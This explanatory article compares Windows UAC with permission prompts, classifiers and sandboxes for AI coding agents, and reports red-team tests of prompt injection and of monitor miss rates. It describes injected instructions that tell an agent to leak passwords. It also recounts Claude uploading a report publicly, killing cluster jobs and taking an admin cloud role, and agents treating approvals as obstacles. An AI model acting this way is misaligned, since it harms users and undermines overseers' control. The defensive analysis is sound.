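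In the first version, turning the feature on let agents read and change files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that later test builds ask for consent when an agent requests access to files. For each agent, the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow".

Each choice covers all six folders, so a user who lets an agent sort holiday photographs also gives it access to the folder containing tax returns. On the same page, Microsoft states as a principle that permissions should be granular, specific and limited in time. "Allow always" meets none of these criteria, though it still gives an agent less access than an ordinary program gets.

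Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and it then applies to every user of the computer. It was off by default and still in preview when Microsoft last updated the page in December 2025. Some coding agents run in the developer's own session instead of a separate workspace. For these, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a way to tag their processes and access tokens so that a company can tell the agent's actions from the developer's.

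A broader plan also covers ordinary programs. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*, published in February 2026, Microsoft promised that Windows would show smartphone-style prompts when a program tries to access the user's files, camera or microphone, or to install other software that the user didn't intend. Users could later review and withdraw their answers. Microsoft also said it would expect apps and AI agents to be more open about what they do.

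UAC covers only administrator rights, while the new Windows prompts would cover some of the user's own data, where infostealers and agents can do the most damage. People would also see more prompts, and Microsoft hasn't said how many it expects.

Microsoft announced a gradual rollout without giving dates, but part of it seems to be arriving. Huculak (2026), in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade*, reported on October 30 that a beta version of Windows 11 had added controls for each app's access to the camera, microphone and location. Those controls don't cover files, which matter more for most agents.

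### Text that steers the agent

Unlike an installer, which does what its programmers wrote, an agent acts partly on text it reads while working, and strangers may have written that text. In prompt injection, an attacker uses such text to give the agent instructions that its user never gave. For example, a developer might ask an agent to look into a bug report from the public that contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the attacker has used the agent's access rights without having to break into anything.

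Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on screen can override an agent's instructions and make it leak data or install malware. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, like the Windows components that attackers used to exploit auto-elevation.

Checking an agent's identity doesn't help much against malicious instructions in the text it reads. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature, which lets Microsoft block a harmful agent later. But a genuine agent has the same signature whether it is following its user or a sentence in a bug report. UAC users had to judge whether they trusted a program's publisher, but an agent can make a harmful request even when its user trusts the publisher completely.

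Anthropic's Claude Code leaves out the contents of files and web pages when it sends an action to the classifier for review, so hostile text that misled the agent can't directly mislead the classifier too. However, the classifier may also miss an innocent reason for an action if that reason was in a file. A separate check scans incoming material for suspicious instructions and warns the agent about them.

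Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defenses, and the company tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 percent succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03 percent with full access.

The results are weak evidence about auto mode, because even with Claude Code's checks off, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps, since Auto-review and the sandbox together cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The test is limited as a comparison of the two companies' products because Anthropic paid for it, both companies' browser tools were replaced with a common one, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review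 shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Harm without administrator rights

Most actions the classifier blocks by default do not need administrator rights on the computer. An agent using a developer's account has the same access as the developer, so it can delete uncommitted work (changes not yet saved to the project's history), publish private code or shut down a company's servers without triggering a UAC or sudo prompt.

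Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode stopped Claude. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs on a computing cluster and to delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of a cloud account. This last case was an elevation of privileges, but it took place in a cloud service, so the operating system was not involved.

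None of the three cases began with an attacker, as far as Anthropic reports. In each, the agent chose a harmful way to finish its task. UAC's designers mostly had to consider hostile programs and careless people, but an agent that isn't hostile can make careless mistakes too.

An agent's actions are often easier to inspect than an installer's. A UAC prompt shows the name of a program that may then make thousands of changes, while an agent's prompt can show the one command it would run or the lines it would change in a file. Developers also keep most of their work under version control, so they can compare a file with its earlier versions and restore them. This is a good reason to let an agent edit tracked files freely and to require approval only for actions that can't be reversed.

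Version control protects only what the developer has saved to it. When a command could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether any exist and tells the classifier before it judges the command. Nobody can make a leaked password secret again, so being able to undo changes helps more against mistakes than against theft. A person who asks an agent to tidy family photographs may have no version control at all.

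### Who explains the request

UAC's dialog gives little information, but its text comes from Windows, whereas some of the explanation in an agent's prompt comes from the agent. A line such as "Run the test suite" is the agent's own description of what it is doing, and many people will find it easier to read than the command below it. If the agent has misunderstood the task or is following injected text, its description may be wrong in the same way as its action.

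Claude Code shows the exact command along with a plain description, so a developer who knows the command can check the description against it. UAC never gave its users that check. Seeing the command helps less when it is long, and it hardly helps users who aren't programmers, because they can judge only the description.

A reviewing model can check long commands without getting bored. Claude Code's classifier works mainly from what the user asked for and what the agent has done, so it doesn't need the agent's own account of its intentions. It can still be fooled or make mistakes. To find the classifier's weaknesses, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were deliberately harsher than ordinary use, so the miss rate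 in ordinary use may be quite different.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company logs its own agents' approval decisions along with the user's requests and the results. If a security tool reports something odd on a computer, an investigator can use these logs to see what the user had asked for, which sudo's log does not record.

### When the agent doesn't ask

An approval prompt is useful only if the agent can't go ahead without approval. Telling a model to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. One reason, according to OpenAI, is that training the main agent to complete the user's task pressures it to treat an approval as another obstacle. OpenAI therefore gives the decision to a separate agent whose only job is to judge the request.

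If a model doesn't reliably stay within the limits set for it, a prompt that appears only when the model chooses to ask offers little protection. Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules, so nothing the model writes can change them. Auto mode also blocks attempts by the agent to operate Claude Code's own controls. Microsoft similarly had to protect the UAC slider in Windows 7 from being changed by programs. But rules that match the text of a command can't control everything a program does once it is running, and Anthropic says its rules for shell commands aren't a security boundary around a program. It recommends a sandbox for limits on files and the network that don't depend on how the command is written.

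Microsoft now offers such limits as part of Windows. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) introduced Execution Containers to developers in June 2026, and Microsoft released them generally on October 7. A developer or company lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. A learning mode blocks and records attempts to use anything off the list, so that administrators can see what the agent needed. According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), Codex already supports Execution Containers, and support from Anthropic is planned.

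*Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft post copied on a Windows forum, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but not change those settings. If the agent decided that changing them was the quickest way to finish, Windows would block it without anyone having to answer a prompt.

Standard user rights already limit what ordinary programs can do. For an agent, someone has to set new limits for each kind of work, because its user's rights are far too broad and no single smaller set suits every task. These limits also can't separate good work from bad. In Microsoft's example, the agent needs permission to change the site's code, which also lets it break the site.
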